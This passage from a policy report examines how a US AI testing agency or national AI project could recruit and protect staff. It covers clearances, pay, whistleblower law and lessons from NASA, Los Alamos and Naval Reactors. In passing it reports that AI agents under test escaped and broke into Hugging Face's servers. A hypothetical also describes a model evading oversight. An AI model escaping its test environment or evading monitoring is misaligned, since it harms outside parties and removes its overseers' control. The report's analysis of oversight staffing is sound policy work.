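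C may not recognize the danger. Many of the fast hiring routes offer appointments of two years or less, so the engineer who investigated the same behavior in an earlier model may already have gone back to a company. C finds an old note that the behavior was harmless, but nobody still on the team can explain how that conclusion was reached.

If C still wants to report it, the clearance is a reason to hesitate. Almost every similar government job requires a clearance, so a superior who questioned C's reliability could damage C's whole career.

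Because the project is secret, C is allowed to consult only people with the same access. Many of them helped build the model and accepted the explanation in the note long ago. An engineer on an open project could show the logs to a researcher at METR.

If C works for a contractor, the company's fee may depend on milestones, such as finishing a training run by a certain date, so a two-week pause could cost it money. That risk can affect safety even if the company's managers are honest, because they may demand stronger evidence for stopping than for continuing.

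The warning may then reach a federal manager who can't tell whether the model is evading oversight, as C thinks, or the monitoring software is faulty, as a senior colleague thinks. Staff cuts make this more likely. *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts* (Will, 2026) quotes Rudolf Rojas, a security lead at the Agriculture Department, on having people check AI's work: "we just don't have the resources anymore." Rojas would give AI agents very limited access and monitor them automatically.

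Weak job protection affects even staff who never lose their jobs. If a manager can dismiss an expert without giving a reason, the expert may decide not to object.

Nobody has measured how much any of this matters in an AI agency, and government employees don't face some of the pressures that exist at companies.

### Why government might do better

Federal testers don't own shares that gain value when a company releases a model on time. Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise not to criticize it, and those who refused risked losing shares that had already vested. The company dropped the practice after journalists reported it. A federal agency has no comparable way to put millions of dollars of an employee's money at stake.

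Public employees also stay longer. In January 2024 the Bureau of Labor Statistics found that they had typically been with their employer for 6.2 years, compared with 3.5 years for private-sector workers, partly because public employees tend to be older. An evaluator who has tested five generations of models may notice a change that a newcomer would miss. An agency loses this advantage if it fills its posts with two-year appointments.

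Federal employees also swear an oath to the Constitution, and their agency doesn't have to sell anything. Congress and inspectors general can demand its records. But public agencies have their own reasons to ignore warnings, including launch dates, tight budgets and promises to Congress, all of which NASA had.

### NASA and the loss of Columbia

The space shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth on February 1, 2003, killing its seven astronauts. A piece of insulating foam had struck the wing during launch. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) concluded that NASA's culture and structure had as much to do with the accident as the foam.

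Staffing was part of the problem. In 1996 NASA began handing most shuttle operations to a single contractor, United Space Alliance. Experienced NASA engineers changed jobs, and less experienced ones moved into management. NASA came to depend on the contractor to find, track and solve problems, and dropped tens of thousands of inspection points that the government had required. The contractor had to meet safety conditions to earn a performance fee, but it kept about a third of any money it saved.

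The damage took years to show. In November 1996, a safety panel reviewed the new contract and found no unacceptable increase in risk. Three years later, after several close calls, another team warned that NASA was treating past success as a reason to accept more risk. A lead AI agency that moved work to contractors could also pass its first safety review while losing the people it would need later.

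Some engineers did try to object. The Debris Assessment Team wanted pictures of the wing while Columbia was in orbit, but the mission's managers didn't obtain them. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board thought the team was well led and had the right expertise. The team's main difficulty was having little direct connection to those managers.

The contractors had lost experience too. The Boeing engineer in Houston who estimated the damage had used the necessary software only twice before. A more experienced Boeing group in California had previously done this kind of analysis.

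Formal permission to object made little difference at NASA. The agency told the Columbia Accident Investigation Board that any employee could stop an operation at "the mere glimmer of a problem", but the board found that this was not so in practice. NASA's safety offices got much of their money from the programs they were supposed to check, an arrangement GAO had criticized in 1990. Warwick reported that Hal Gehman, who chaired the board, blamed the loss of NASA's "system of checks and balances". The board recommended an independent engineering authority.

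Reliance on contractors can't be the whole explanation. The shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, ten years before the contract, and investigators found similar failings. NASA had required a contractor to prove that the launch was unsafe, when it should have asked for proof that the launch was safe. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board also pointed to pressure to finish the International Space Station and to a shuttle budget that had lost 40% of its purchasing power in a decade.

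*Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006) describes another explanation, from the sociologist Diane Vaughan, who largely wrote one of the report's later chapters. She argues that NASA's staff gradually came to see abnormal events as normal. Foam had hit earlier shuttles and they had landed safely, so foam strikes no longer seemed alarming. Career civil servants could get used to such events as easily as contractors, and perhaps more easily, since they would have seen more harmless strikes.

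The Columbia investigation is therefore better evidence for the narrower claim that an agency's own experts must be able to challenge its contractors and go directly to whoever can stop the work.

### Lapses at Los Alamos

Los Alamos had serious lapses under two kinds of operator, so its record is a rough test of whether large fees make a laboratory less safe. In July 2004, when the University of California ran it alone for a small fee, the director stopped nearly all work because two classified disks seemed to be missing and a laser had injured a student's eye. Investigators later concluded that the disks had never existed. Parts of the laboratory stayed closed for months, and estimates of the cost ranged from about $120 million to $370 million. The director publicly blamed a "cowboy" attitude among the staff, and many scientists resented the accusation.

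The company that took over the laboratory in 2006 could earn a much larger fee. In August 2011 technicians there placed eight plutonium rods side by side to photograph them, breaking rules meant to prevent an accidental nuclear chain reaction. According to press accounts, most of the laboratory's specialists in preventing such reactions, perhaps a dozen people, then left, many because they were frustrated that managers did not take their advice seriously. In 2013 the director halted work in the main plutonium building, which was central to the nuclear weapons program. Full operations took years to resume, partly because the laboratory had too few of these specialists.

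In February 2014 a drum of radioactive waste from Los Alamos burst at an underground storage site in New Mexico. Workers had packed the waste with organic cat litter, which reacted with chemicals in the drum. The laboratory had been hurrying to meet a June deadline for removing waste, and Energy Department investigators concluded that better procedures would have prevented the accident. The department cut that year's fee for the company running the laboratory by about 90%.

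The deadline may have contributed, but so did a plain mistake, a departure from the earlier practice of using a mineral absorbent. Lapses occurred under both operators, so a large fee is probably not the main cause. Old buildings and dangerous materials would make the work hard for any operator.

Los Alamos may also look worse than other places because outsiders watch it closely. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, an independent federal body, keeps inspectors at the laboratory and regularly publishes their findings. A secret AI project with no such inspectors could have just as many lapses without the public hearing of them.

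### Naval Reactors

The program responsible for the reactors in US submarines and aircraft carriers has one of the best safety records in government. Naval Reactors, a joint office of the Navy and the Energy Department, counts more than 7,000 reactor-years of operation without a reactor accident. (One reactor running for a year is one reactor-year.)

Admiral Hyman Rickover led the Naval Reactors program from 1949 to 1982 and personally interviewed the engineers and officers who wanted to join. Later directors have kept up the interviews. A 1982 order, which Congress later wrote into law, set the director's normal term at eight years. Only eight people led the program between 1949 and 2024.

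Naval Reactors headquarters keeps control of technical decisions, and its representatives at laboratories and shipyards report directly to the director. The program depends on contractors to run its two main laboratories, much as NASA depended on its contractors, but the engineers at headquarters know enough to overrule them.

The Columbia board studied Naval Reactors as a possible model for NASA. It found that the program welcomed minority opinions and bad news, and that when nobody disagreed with a proposal, managers had to look for objections themselves. The program also recorded the reason for every technical requirement, so a new engineer could find out why a rule existed. By 2003, the program had taught more than 5,000 of its people about the Challenger accident.

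Other things may explain much of the record. The program has had steady funding and spent decades improving one basic type of reactor. It also controls design, training and operation, while a federal AI tester sees a company's model only near the end of its development. The record also rests largely on the program's own count. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board has no authority over the program, and much of its work is classified. GAO inspected its facilities around 1991 and found no significant deficiencies. A serious accident would be hard to hide, but outsiders know much less about small accidents there than at Los Alamos.

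A powerful, long-serving director can also be hard to correct. Rickover stayed until he was 82, and in 1985 the Navy censured him for accepting gifts from General Dynamics, a submarine builder he had overseen.

AI also changes much faster than naval reactors, so an engineer's experience from eight years ago is less useful. Still, an AI agency could copy some of these practices at almost no cost, such as recording why each safety rule exists and requiring managers to look for objections when nobody has raised any.

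### How the four homes protect dissent

Whistleblower laws mainly cover reports of lawbreaking, gross mismanagement or a substantial and specific danger to the public. They may not protect an evaluator who only argues that a test was too easy. The consequences of making a protected report depend on the employer.

CAISSI's staff and most Defense Department civilians come under the ordinary civil-service rules, which the Congressional Research Service's *Schedule Policy/Career* (2026) explains. The agency must normally give permanent employees notice before dismissing them, and they can appeal to the Merit Systems Protection Board, an independent body that works much like a court. The Office of Special Counsel, a separate agency, investigates retaliation against whistleblowers.

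New employees have fewer rights to appeal a dismissal. People in the competitive service usually get full appeal rights after one year. Nonveterans in the excepted service usually get them after two years, which is when a Tech Force recruit's term ends. Whistleblower protection begins on the first day, but it helps only if the employee can connect the dismissal to a protected report.

At the NSA, only veterans can generally appeal a dismissal to the Merit Systems Protection Board. Staff can take an urgent concern to an inspector general, who can send it to Congress through the head of the agency. In 2019, however, the acting director of national intelligence withheld from Congress for several weeks a complaint that an inspector general had found credible. An NSA employee who suffers retaliation can ask inspectors general to investigate, but can't normally have a court decide the case.

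Livermore's scientists work for a contractor, so they have no civil-service appeals. They can report retaliation to the Energy Department's inspector general and, if that brings no relief, sue their employer before a federal jury. The department's own complaint program can also order the contractor to rehire someone.

GAO found in 2016 that the department had issued contractors only two violation notices for retaliation in 20 years. But the department does have a formal process for technical disagreements about safety, health and the environment. Extending that process to the behavior of models would be a good start for an AI project.

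| Home | Appeal against dismissal | Who handles retaliation complaints | Can a court review the complaint? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Department | Usually, after one or two years; temporary experts have less protection | Office of Special Counsel, then the Merit Systems Protection Board | Yes, on appeal from the board |
| Livermore | Only under company policy and employment law | Energy Department or its inspector general | Yes, sometimes with a jury |
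| NSA | Generally only veterans | Inspectors general and the agency's head | Generally no |
| CAISSI | Usually, after probation | Office of Special Counsel, then the Merit Systems Protection Board | Yes, on appeal from the board |

### When the government withdraws a clearance

Losing a clearance can defeat all of these protections. The Navy denied a clearance to Thomas Egan, a laborer at a submarine base, because of past convictions and a drinking problem, then dismissed him because his job required one. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court held that the Merit Systems Protection Board could not review whether the Navy was right to deny the clearance. The board could check only whether the job required a clearance, whether the Navy had denied it, and whether the Navy had followed the proper steps.

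The Court reasoned that predicting who might endanger secrets is a matter for the executive branch, and that nobody has a right to a clearance. This is sensible in many cases, since judges have little experience making such predictions. But it also lets an agency with a bad motive avoid much of the scrutiny by calling a dismissal a security decision. In a case about a CIA employee the same year, the Court ruled that courts could still hear some constitutional claims.

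Government rules forbid officials from revoking a clearance to punish lawful whistleblowing. Employees can appeal within the executive branch, and the Energy Department gives its staff and its contractors' staff a hearing before an administrative judge. A scientist at Livermore may therefore get a fuller hearing than someone at the NSA.

AI specialists risk losing their clearances. In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then the director of national intelligence, revoked the clearances of 37 current and former officials, including Vinh Nguyen, the NSA's chief data scientist, whose work included AI. Gabbard accused members of the group of politicizing or leaking intelligence but did not publish evidence against each person, so outsiders can't tell whether the decisions were justified. Nguyen's colleagues probably couldn't either. Even a justified decision can frighten other staff if they don't know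 the reason for it.

### The 2025 dismissals and Schedule Policy/Career

In February 2025 the administration began dismissing probationary employees, most of them in their first year or two in a job. Agencies dismissed about 25,000 within weeks. Many of the dismissal letters cited poor performance, although some recipients had excellent reviews. In September a federal judge ruled that OPM had acted unlawfully in directing the dismissals, but he did not order agencies to take the employees back.

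The cuts affected several organizations that could house a lead AI agency. NIST dismissed about 70 people. NNSA, which oversees Livermore, dismissed more than 300 and reversed nearly all of those dismissals within days. It then struggled to reach some of the employees because it had already cut off their email.

A new AI agency would be especially vulnerable to a repeat because nearly all of the testing body's 100 people would be on probation during its first year. Under an order Trump signed in April 2025, probationary employees also lose their jobs automatically unless the agency certifies that keeping them serves the public interest.

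Schedule Policy/Career, a new category of the excepted service for career officials who influence policy, affects more senior staff. OPM issued the final rule for it in February 2026, and in early June Trump moved about 8,000 high-ranking civil servants into it by executive order. Hsu (2026) reported in *Trump strips job protections from 8,000 federal workers* that agencies can now dismiss these people for any reason. Some of the posts are at the Defense Department, according to Wagner (2026) in *Trump strips civil-service protections from thousands of feds*. He added in *Trump’s edict making 8,000 feds at-will employees draws swift outcry* (2026) that agencies had only a week to reclassify the posts.

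People in the new category lose the usual notice and appeals, and they can no longer take retaliation complaints to the Office of Special Counsel. OPM (2026) says retaliation is still forbidden, but the agency that employs the whistleblower will now enforce the ban. If CAISSI's leaders punished an evaluator in this category for raising a warning, the evaluator would have to complain to the Commerce Department.

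According to the Congressional Research Service, the administration has interpreted the category to include people "viewing, circulating, or otherwise working with" unpublished policy proposals. An evaluator who drafts guidance as well as running tests might therefore belong in it, though one who only runs tests may not. In a small office like CAISSI, the most experienced evaluators are likely to do some of this policy work.

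OPM argues that the rule lets agencies remove officials who are corrupt, bring partisanship into their work or perform badly. An AI agency could benefit from that, since a senior evaluator who can't do the job is dangerous too. But the president can make poor performers easier to dismiss without removing whistleblowers' access to an outside investigator. FedManager reported that about 94% of the more than 40,000 comments opposed the rule, but people who comment on proposed rules are rarely a representative sample.

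The order appears to remain in force while unions and other groups challenge the policy in court. Separate cases could matter even more. The administration has dismissed some employees without the usual procedures, claiming that Article II of the Constitution, which sets out the president's powers, allows this. In June a full federal appeals court agreed to hear one challenge, which such courts normally do only for their most important cases (Wagner, 2026, *In rare move, full appeals court agrees to hear case*). In October Judge Jesse Furman ruled against these dismissals in New York, writing that the administration's argument would "unsettle the very equilibrium of this nation's constitutional system" (Wagner, 2026, *Judge*).

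If the administration ultimately wins, appeal rights could give staff little protection at any federal agency. Livermore's scientists would keep theirs, since the president doesn't employ them.

The officials who hear complaints have also lost job security. In January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, including the Defense Department's. He also removed the head of the Office of Special Counsel and a member of the Merit Systems Protection Board. The board then went about six months without enough members to decide appeals. A researcher deciding whether to report a danger could reasonably wonder whether anyone would hear the case.

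### CAISSI's leaders in 2026

*Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that in April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, to direct the office, then replaced him before he had finished the paperwork for joining. His replacement was Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, says that the director "was hired and then fired within days". The two accounts differ over how far the appointment had gone.

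The department thanked Burns and said only that it had decided to go in another direction. Mitchell noted that Anthropic was in a dispute with the administration at the time. If the dispute was the reason, experience at a frontier company can count against a candidate even when it provides the skill the office needs.

Fall resigned after three months. A Commerce official told Axios that the appointment had always been temporary, though the department had introduced him in April simply as the next director. Arvind Raman, who had become head of NIST a few weeks earlier, took over as acting director. The department expected to name a permanent director within weeks but had not done so by early November.

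In October the administration planned to have three senior CAISSI officials report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A White House official attributed the plan to poor coordination with the Commerce Department, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). Former officials told the Associated Press that the arrangement was informal.

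The office has also stopped publishing its findings on AI systems, and in August members of Congress began asking why. Some critics fear officials could now soften or suppress findings that embarrass the industry. Others think closeness to the president could bring the office more influence and money, ABC News reported. The office's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

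No evidence has emerged that anyone has changed a CAISSI finding for political reasons, but outsiders would be unlikely to notice while the office publishes nothing. Turnover among directors also makes it harder for staff to object. An evaluator who persuades one director that a test is inadequate may have to start again with the next, and staff can't easily predict how an acting director will respond to bad news. Congress could give the director a fixed term, as it did for Naval Reactors, although the courts might still let the president dismiss the director early.

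### OpenAI's dismissal of three researchers

Companies have these problems too. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About two months later, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni.

According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three researchers it fired "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". The company denied that the dismissals concerned safety or speaking out, but gave few details. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* that the company had checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages switched on in their chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood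 Research.

The researchers say they never gave OpenAI's confidential information to anyone outside the company. Korbak said OpenAI told him the problem was how he had communicated with METR, which the company had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. He replied that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on ways to keep AI systems open to monitoring. The researchers wrote in their letter that he removed sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes OpenAI fired the researchers for putting safety ahead of the company's short-term interests.

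Both accounts could be partly true. The three may have broken a rule while doing work they considered essential for safety, and OpenAI may have enforced the rule more strictly because of what that work involved. Without the messages or the investigation's findings, outsiders can't tell. Nolan (2026) points out in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* that AI companies alone decide what the public learns about their safety incidents.

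Twenty House Democrats asked OpenAI to explain the dismissals by November 13. Their letter also cites a New York Times report that two employees had warned executives, months before the Hugging Face breach, that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives reportedly replied that testing had to move quickly to ship the models on time. This resembles the schedule pressure that investigators found at NASA, but the OpenAI account is anonymous and third-hand.

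A federal agency might not have treated the three any better. Federal employees who do official business on a private messaging service must save a copy of their messages in the government's records, so using disappearing messages could break the law. On a classified project, discussing the work on a personal phone could be a crime.

The researchers would probably have had a better chance of contesting the decision if they had worked at CAISI, finished probation and been outside Schedule Policy/Career, because the office would have had to show its evidence to an outside board. A California law in force since January 2026 protects AI company staff who report catastrophic risks to the authorities or to certain people inside the company, but it doesn't clearly cover conversations with an outside evaluator such as METR.

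At the NSA, Korbak, Wang and Balesni would have had less protection and could have told the public much less. They were at least able to post their letter online, whereas a researcher who lost a job over the safety of a classified model would risk prosecution by describing what the model had done.

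## Comparing the candidate agencies on two staffing plans

Suppose each of the four candidate agencies picked its first choice for every post, 100 people for the testing body or 1,000 for the development project, and made all the offers over nine months. Some people would be ineligible, some would decline, and some who accepted would still be waiting for a clearance after 12 months. Multiplying the number of offers by the share of people who get past each obstacle gives a rough count of how many would be at work by then.

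Nobody has measured most of these shares, so the percentages below are guesses, with a low and a high case for each. The exception is the last share, which is calculated from the waiting times.

### Filling the 100-person testing body

The estimates rest on these assumptions:

- Between 60% and 80% of the people wanted are US citizens, and another 10% are permanent residents. Only Livermore hires permanent residents, and only for posts that need no clearance.
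- Livermore gets the most acceptances because it pays the most, and CAISSI comes next because its mission appeals to safety researchers. Some candidates would refuse to work for the Defense Department, and more would refuse the NSA's secrecy and polygraph.
- At CAISSI and Livermore, 40 of the 100 posts need a clearance. At the Defense Department 80 do, and at the NSA all of them.
- A clearance takes five to eight months, or nine to twelve at the NSA. People who don't need one always start in time.

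CAISSI's "ready in time" share depends on how long clearances take. Its 60 open posts all count. If a clearance takes eight months, the other 40% of hires will be cleared by the end of the year only if they get their offer in the first four of the nine months, and 44% of them do. The low figure is therefore 60% plus 44% of 40%, or 78%.

| Home | Eligible | Accept | Ready in time | At work, of the first 100 wanted | Offers needed to fill 100 posts |
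|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Department | 60–80% | 15–30% | 56–82% | 5–20 | 510–2,000 |
| Livermore | 66–86% | 25–45% | 78–91% | 13–35 | 280–780 |
| NSA | 60–80% | 10–25% | 0–33% | 0–7 | 1,500 or more |
| CAISSI | 60–80% | 20–40% | 78–91% | 9–29 | 340–1,070 |

In the high case for CAISSI, for example, 100 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.91 comes to 29 people. The last column assumes that the second and third choices behave like the first.

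No agency fills even half of its posts with the people it most wants. In the high case, Livermore and CAISSI could reach 100 staff by working down a list of a few hundred people. In the low case, CAISSI would have to approach more than 1,000 qualified people, but the frontier companies employ only hundreds of safety and security researchers.

The order of the top two depends on the acceptance rate, which is the weakest guess in the table. CAISSI would overtake Livermore if about eight percentage points more of its candidates accepted, which could easily happen. Livermore is about an hour from San Francisco and designs nuclear weapons, and some safety researchers would take less money to work elsewhere. Letting CAISSI hire permanent residents for its open posts would add only one or two people for every 100 it wanted, although one of them might be as good as Recruit B.

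The NSA's main obstacle is the wait for clearances. If it made every offer on the first day and each clearance took nine months, it would have 20 people at work, the same as the Defense Department's best result. The Defense Department's difficulty is mostly that candidates turn down its offers. Even if it opened as many posts to uncleared staff as CAISSI does, it would gain only about two people in the high case.

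### Filling the 1,000-person development project

The project's models would be secret, so the estimates assume that 80% of posts need a clearance at every agency except the NSA, where all posts do. They also assume that a smaller share of candidates are citizens, 50% to 70%, because the project needs so many researchers with doctorates. The acceptance rate falls steeply because most candidates hold large equity awards and already do similar work.

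| Home | Eligible | Accept | Ready in time | At work, of the first 1,000 wanted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Department | 50–70% | 2–8% | 56–82% | 6–46 |
| Livermore | 52–72% | 5–20% | 56–82% | 14–118 |
| NSA | 50–70% | 1–5% | 0–33% | 0–12 |
| CAISSI | 50–70% | 1–5% | 56–82% | 3–29 |

At best, Livermore fills 118 of the 1,000 posts. At that rate, it would have to make offers to about 8,500 people to fill them all, well above Anthropic's entire staff of 5,300.

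Livermore's lead here comes almost entirely from higher pay. If Congress did not fund the higher salaries, or the Energy Department did not approve them, and Livermore's acceptance rate fell to the Defense Department's 8%, Livermore would end up with 47 people and the Defense Department with 46. But higher pay could not solve the problem alone. Even if every candidate accepted, citizenship and clearance requirements would limit Livermore to about 590 of its first 1,000 candidates.

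Even if these guesses are off by a factor of two or three, no candidate agency could staff a frontier project within a year by recruiting people one at a time. An agency would have to bring in whole teams under contract with a company, or start with a smaller project and take several years.

### Rating the four homes

The ratings below are judgments about the testing body. "Good" means that a home agency's rules and resources would seldom hinder it, and "weak" means that they often would.

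| Home | Pay | Speed | Clearance | Access to noncitizens | In-house expertise | Protection of dissent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Department | Fair | Fair | Fair | Weak | Fair | Fair |
| Livermore | Good | Good | Fair | Fair | Good | Fair |
| NSA | Fair | Weak | Weak | Weak | Good, mainly in cyber | Weak |
| CAISSI | Weak | Fair | Good | Weak | Good, but few people | Fair |

Livermore scores best overall in the table, but the criteria shouldn't carry equal weight. An office that tested only for cyberattack abilities could start with people the NSA already employs and has cleared, so the NSA's slowness with new recruits would hardly matter. For the development project, pay and clearances matter most, at least until the model becomes dangerous. After that, protection of dissent might matter most.

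### How Britain staffed its AI Security Institute

Britain has tried something close to the testing plan. Its AI Security Institute, part of the science and technology department, began in mid-2023 as a task force with £100 million and the prime minister's personal backing. Ian Hogarth, the technology investor who led the task force, said the department had one full-time frontier AI researcher when he arrived.

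The institute had more than 30 technical staff by May 2024 and more than 100 by 2025. It reached about a third of the testing body's target in its first year and took roughly two years to meet it in full, with more political support than CAISSI has had. A plan to hire 100 staff in 12 months is probably too ambitious for any of the four candidate agencies.

The recruits included senior people from the companies. Geoffrey Irving, the chief scientist, came from Google DeepMind and had worked at OpenAI before that. Jade Leung, the chief technology officer, came from OpenAI.

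The institute hired them without matching their pay. Its job notices in 2025 offered technical staff £65,000 to £145,000 a year. At the upper end, about half of that was a special allowance on top of an ordinary civil-service salary. At $1.30 to the pound, £145,000 is $188,500, which is a little below the General Schedule cap and less than a fifth of the £794,000 average wage at OpenAI's British subsidiary. Salaries are generally lower in London than in San Francisco, so the American cap would be a bigger obstacle to hiring, but the comparison still suggests that a ceiling near $200,000 does not by itself prevent a government from building a good testing body.

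The institute's clearance and nationality rules also helped, as did a budget about eight times CAISSI's. New staff can usually start after a basic identity and criminal-record check and get a higher clearance later if the job requires one. Besides Britons, the institute can hire Irish citizens, some other Europeans, and Commonwealth citizens, such as Canadians, Indians and Australians, who have the right to work in Britain. Someone like B, a Chinese citizen, would normally still be excluded.

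The British institute's staff retention is harder to judge because it doesn't appear to publish a turnover rate. If researchers stay for two years and then return to a company at several times the salary, the institute may have a permanent recruiting problem that its headcount doesn't show. Its early success also came when few governments were hiring such people, whereas an American agency would compete with the institute as well as with the companies.

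### Borrowed staff, joint offices and new agencies

Instead of accepting one home's weaknesses, a president could try to combine the strengths of several.

The easiest way is for the lead agency to borrow staff. The Economy Act lets one federal agency pay another for work, so CAISSI could remain in charge while Livermore employed most of the testers. Suppose CAISSI hired 20 federal staff to check the results, Livermore hired 60, and the NSA lent 20 cyber specialists who already held clearances. At the rates above, CAISSI and Livermore would together have to make about 240 to 680 offers, roughly a third fewer than if CAISSI hired all 100 people.

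The saving has drawbacks. The NSA would lose 20 specialists it needs for its own work, and would be tempted to recall them in a crisis, when CAISSI needed them most. People on loan also know that their next promotion depends on the agency that lent them. CAISSI's leaders could not directly manage the contractor's 60 people at Livermore.

*A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, a proposal published by the Federation of American Scientists, would enlarge CAISI and give it separate directorates for evaluations, research and emergency response. CAISI would coordinate with the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security Departments and the intelligence agencies. Its hiring powers would be stronger, with direct-hire authority, excepted-service posts and its own competitive pay. These are meant for "exceptional American talent", so the proposal apparently would not help B.

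In a jointly run office, two departments share control from the start, as the Navy and the Energy Department do at Naval Reactors. Each department could employ the people its rules suit best, but two colleagues doing the same tests might then have different salaries, different bosses and different rights if they object to a result. Naval Reactors has a single powerful director to settle disputes between its parent departments. An AI office without such a director might end up needing separate approvals from both departments.

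PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) also describes CAISSI's informal reporting line to the White House, which is a looser form of shared control. This reporting line gives the office no new hiring powers and makes it less clear who would protect an evaluator who reports bad news.

Congress could also create a new body with its own personnel law. It has done this for the main financial regulators, which compete with banks and law firms for staff. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) lost about a third of its staff between 1998 and 2000, according to GAO. In January 2002 Congress let it pay as much as the banking regulators, and fewer people left in the following years, though the market for financial jobs had also weakened. The SEC's top salaries are now well above the General Schedule cap but still far below a frontier researcher's pay.

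The boldest option is a new department. Senator Bernie Sanders unveiled a bill in September that would permanently ban superintelligence and create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence to police the industry (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). A new department could have personnel rules designed for AI specialists from the start, but it would initially lack experts, cleared offices and a personnel staff. For its first year or more, it would have to borrow most of its people from the agencies it was meant to replace.

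### What the bills in Congress say about hiring

Several pending bills would strengthen the civilian option, and they differ greatly in how much attention their sponsors gave to staff.

The House bill on a NIST center has the most explicit hiring clause. Under the House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), the commerce secretary could appoint up to 15 scientific, engineering and professional staff for the center outside the normal rules on appointment and pay. Their salaries could be as high as the vice president's, which is $292,300 in 2026. The center could exchange staff with similar institutes in friendly countries, presumably including Britain's. Each year the secretary would have to report the center's staffing gaps to Congress and suggest remedies.

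Fifteen posts would be enough for the testing body's team leaders. The budget is a bigger problem. The bill authorizes $20 million a year, and salaries alone for 100 people at the General Schedule cap would cost $19.7 million, leaving almost nothing for benefits, computers or more staff. The center would also close five years after the bill became law, which might put off people looking for a permanent job.

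NIST can already appoint up to 15 "critical technical experts" outside the civil-service rules and its usual pay cap, but this authority is due to expire in 2027. The Senate bill, the *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026*, which Senator Todd Young introduced with three colleagues in February, would raise the limit to 30 and extend the authority to the end of 2035. If both bills passed, NIST could have 45 such posts, although 30 of them would have to serve the whole institute.

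The same Senate bill would make outside help more cumbersome to use. Before fellows, contractors or consultants could do AI work under the act, they and the agency's head would have to certify that the work would not include inherently governmental functions. The agency would send each certificate to the White House budget office and Congress, and its inspector general would audit the arrangement every year, including who paid the fellows. These rules are a reasonable safeguard against companies placing their own people in government, but they would also mean more paperwork for a nonprofit that wanted to lend B.

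The FRONTIER Act no longer has the staffing provisions of an earlier draft, the Great American AI Act. That draft would have established CAISI in law and authorized $100 million a year for 2027 to 2029, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *GAAIA discussion draft section by section*. It would also have let CAISI pay technical experts above the General Schedule. With that annual budget, CAISI could have paid 100 people $400,000 each and had $60 million left.

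The version that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July instead gave the work to a new under secretary of commerce for AI security. *FRONTIER Act section by section*, also from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, gives that official 180 days to write three sets of rules, including minimum requirements for developers' safety plans and rules for licensing outside verifiers. But an essay on the LessWrong forum, *the frontier act barely creates its implementing office*, points out that the only provision creating the post was in the definitions. The July bill had no special hiring authority, no authorized budget and very little power to charge fees. The essay predicts an "unprepared, underpowered office". That seems right for the July text, since many recruits would need more than 180 days to get a clearance.

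Trahan has since revised the bill, which is now one of three competing proposals for a stronger regulator in Commerce. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the proposals' powers over developers, not their terms for staff, but we can still infer a good deal from those powers about how many people each proposal would require.

Government staff would have the most to do under the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer. It would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used them, even internally. If, as a guess, five companies each needed ten evaluators, those 50 people would be half of the testing body. The sponsors' announcement from Jacobs's office describes strong oversight, civil penalties and emergency powers, but no special pay or hiring authority. Most of the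 draft's measures would not start for 18 months, according to Hashim and colleagues. That is a long grace period for developers, but a new regulator could use all of it to recruit.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, which he introduced on December 3, would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Like the revised FRONTIER Act, it relies on independent verification organizations to do the testing. These organizations could pay market salaries and employ noncitizens, so B could work for one immediately. The government would need fewer testers, but it would still need some to judge whether the verifiers were careful.

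The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) questions whether outsourcing is worthwhile. The institute argues that government testing might be faster and more independent than building a new private industry of assessors, since there are only about five frontier developers. It also warns that a rule requiring tests before release "binds in proportion to CAISI's capacity". A regulator with too few evaluators would have to delay models or approve them without proper review, and commercial and political pressure would make approval the more likely choice.

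A useful comparison of the final texts would therefore cover the number of special posts, their pay ceiling, the authorized budget and the date the hiring authority ends. If a bill gave the regulator strong powers over developers but included none of these, the regulator would have to compete for staff under Commerce's existing rules.

### Staff in proposals for a centralized project

People who write about a single national AI project usually spend more time on chips, security and China than on recruitment.

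Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* that the government would take charge of frontier AI within a few years. He imagined a core team of a few hundred researchers moving to a secure location. They would face severe vetting, constant monitoring and much less freedom to leave. He left the legal form open but suggested the companies might join more or less voluntarily and work with the government much as large defense contractors do.

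That arrangement avoids the worst of the pay problem, because researchers could stay on a company's payroll and keep their stock, but it does not avoid the citizenship problem. If the core team had 300 people and 50% to 70% were citizens, 90 to 150 of them could not make the move under present rules.

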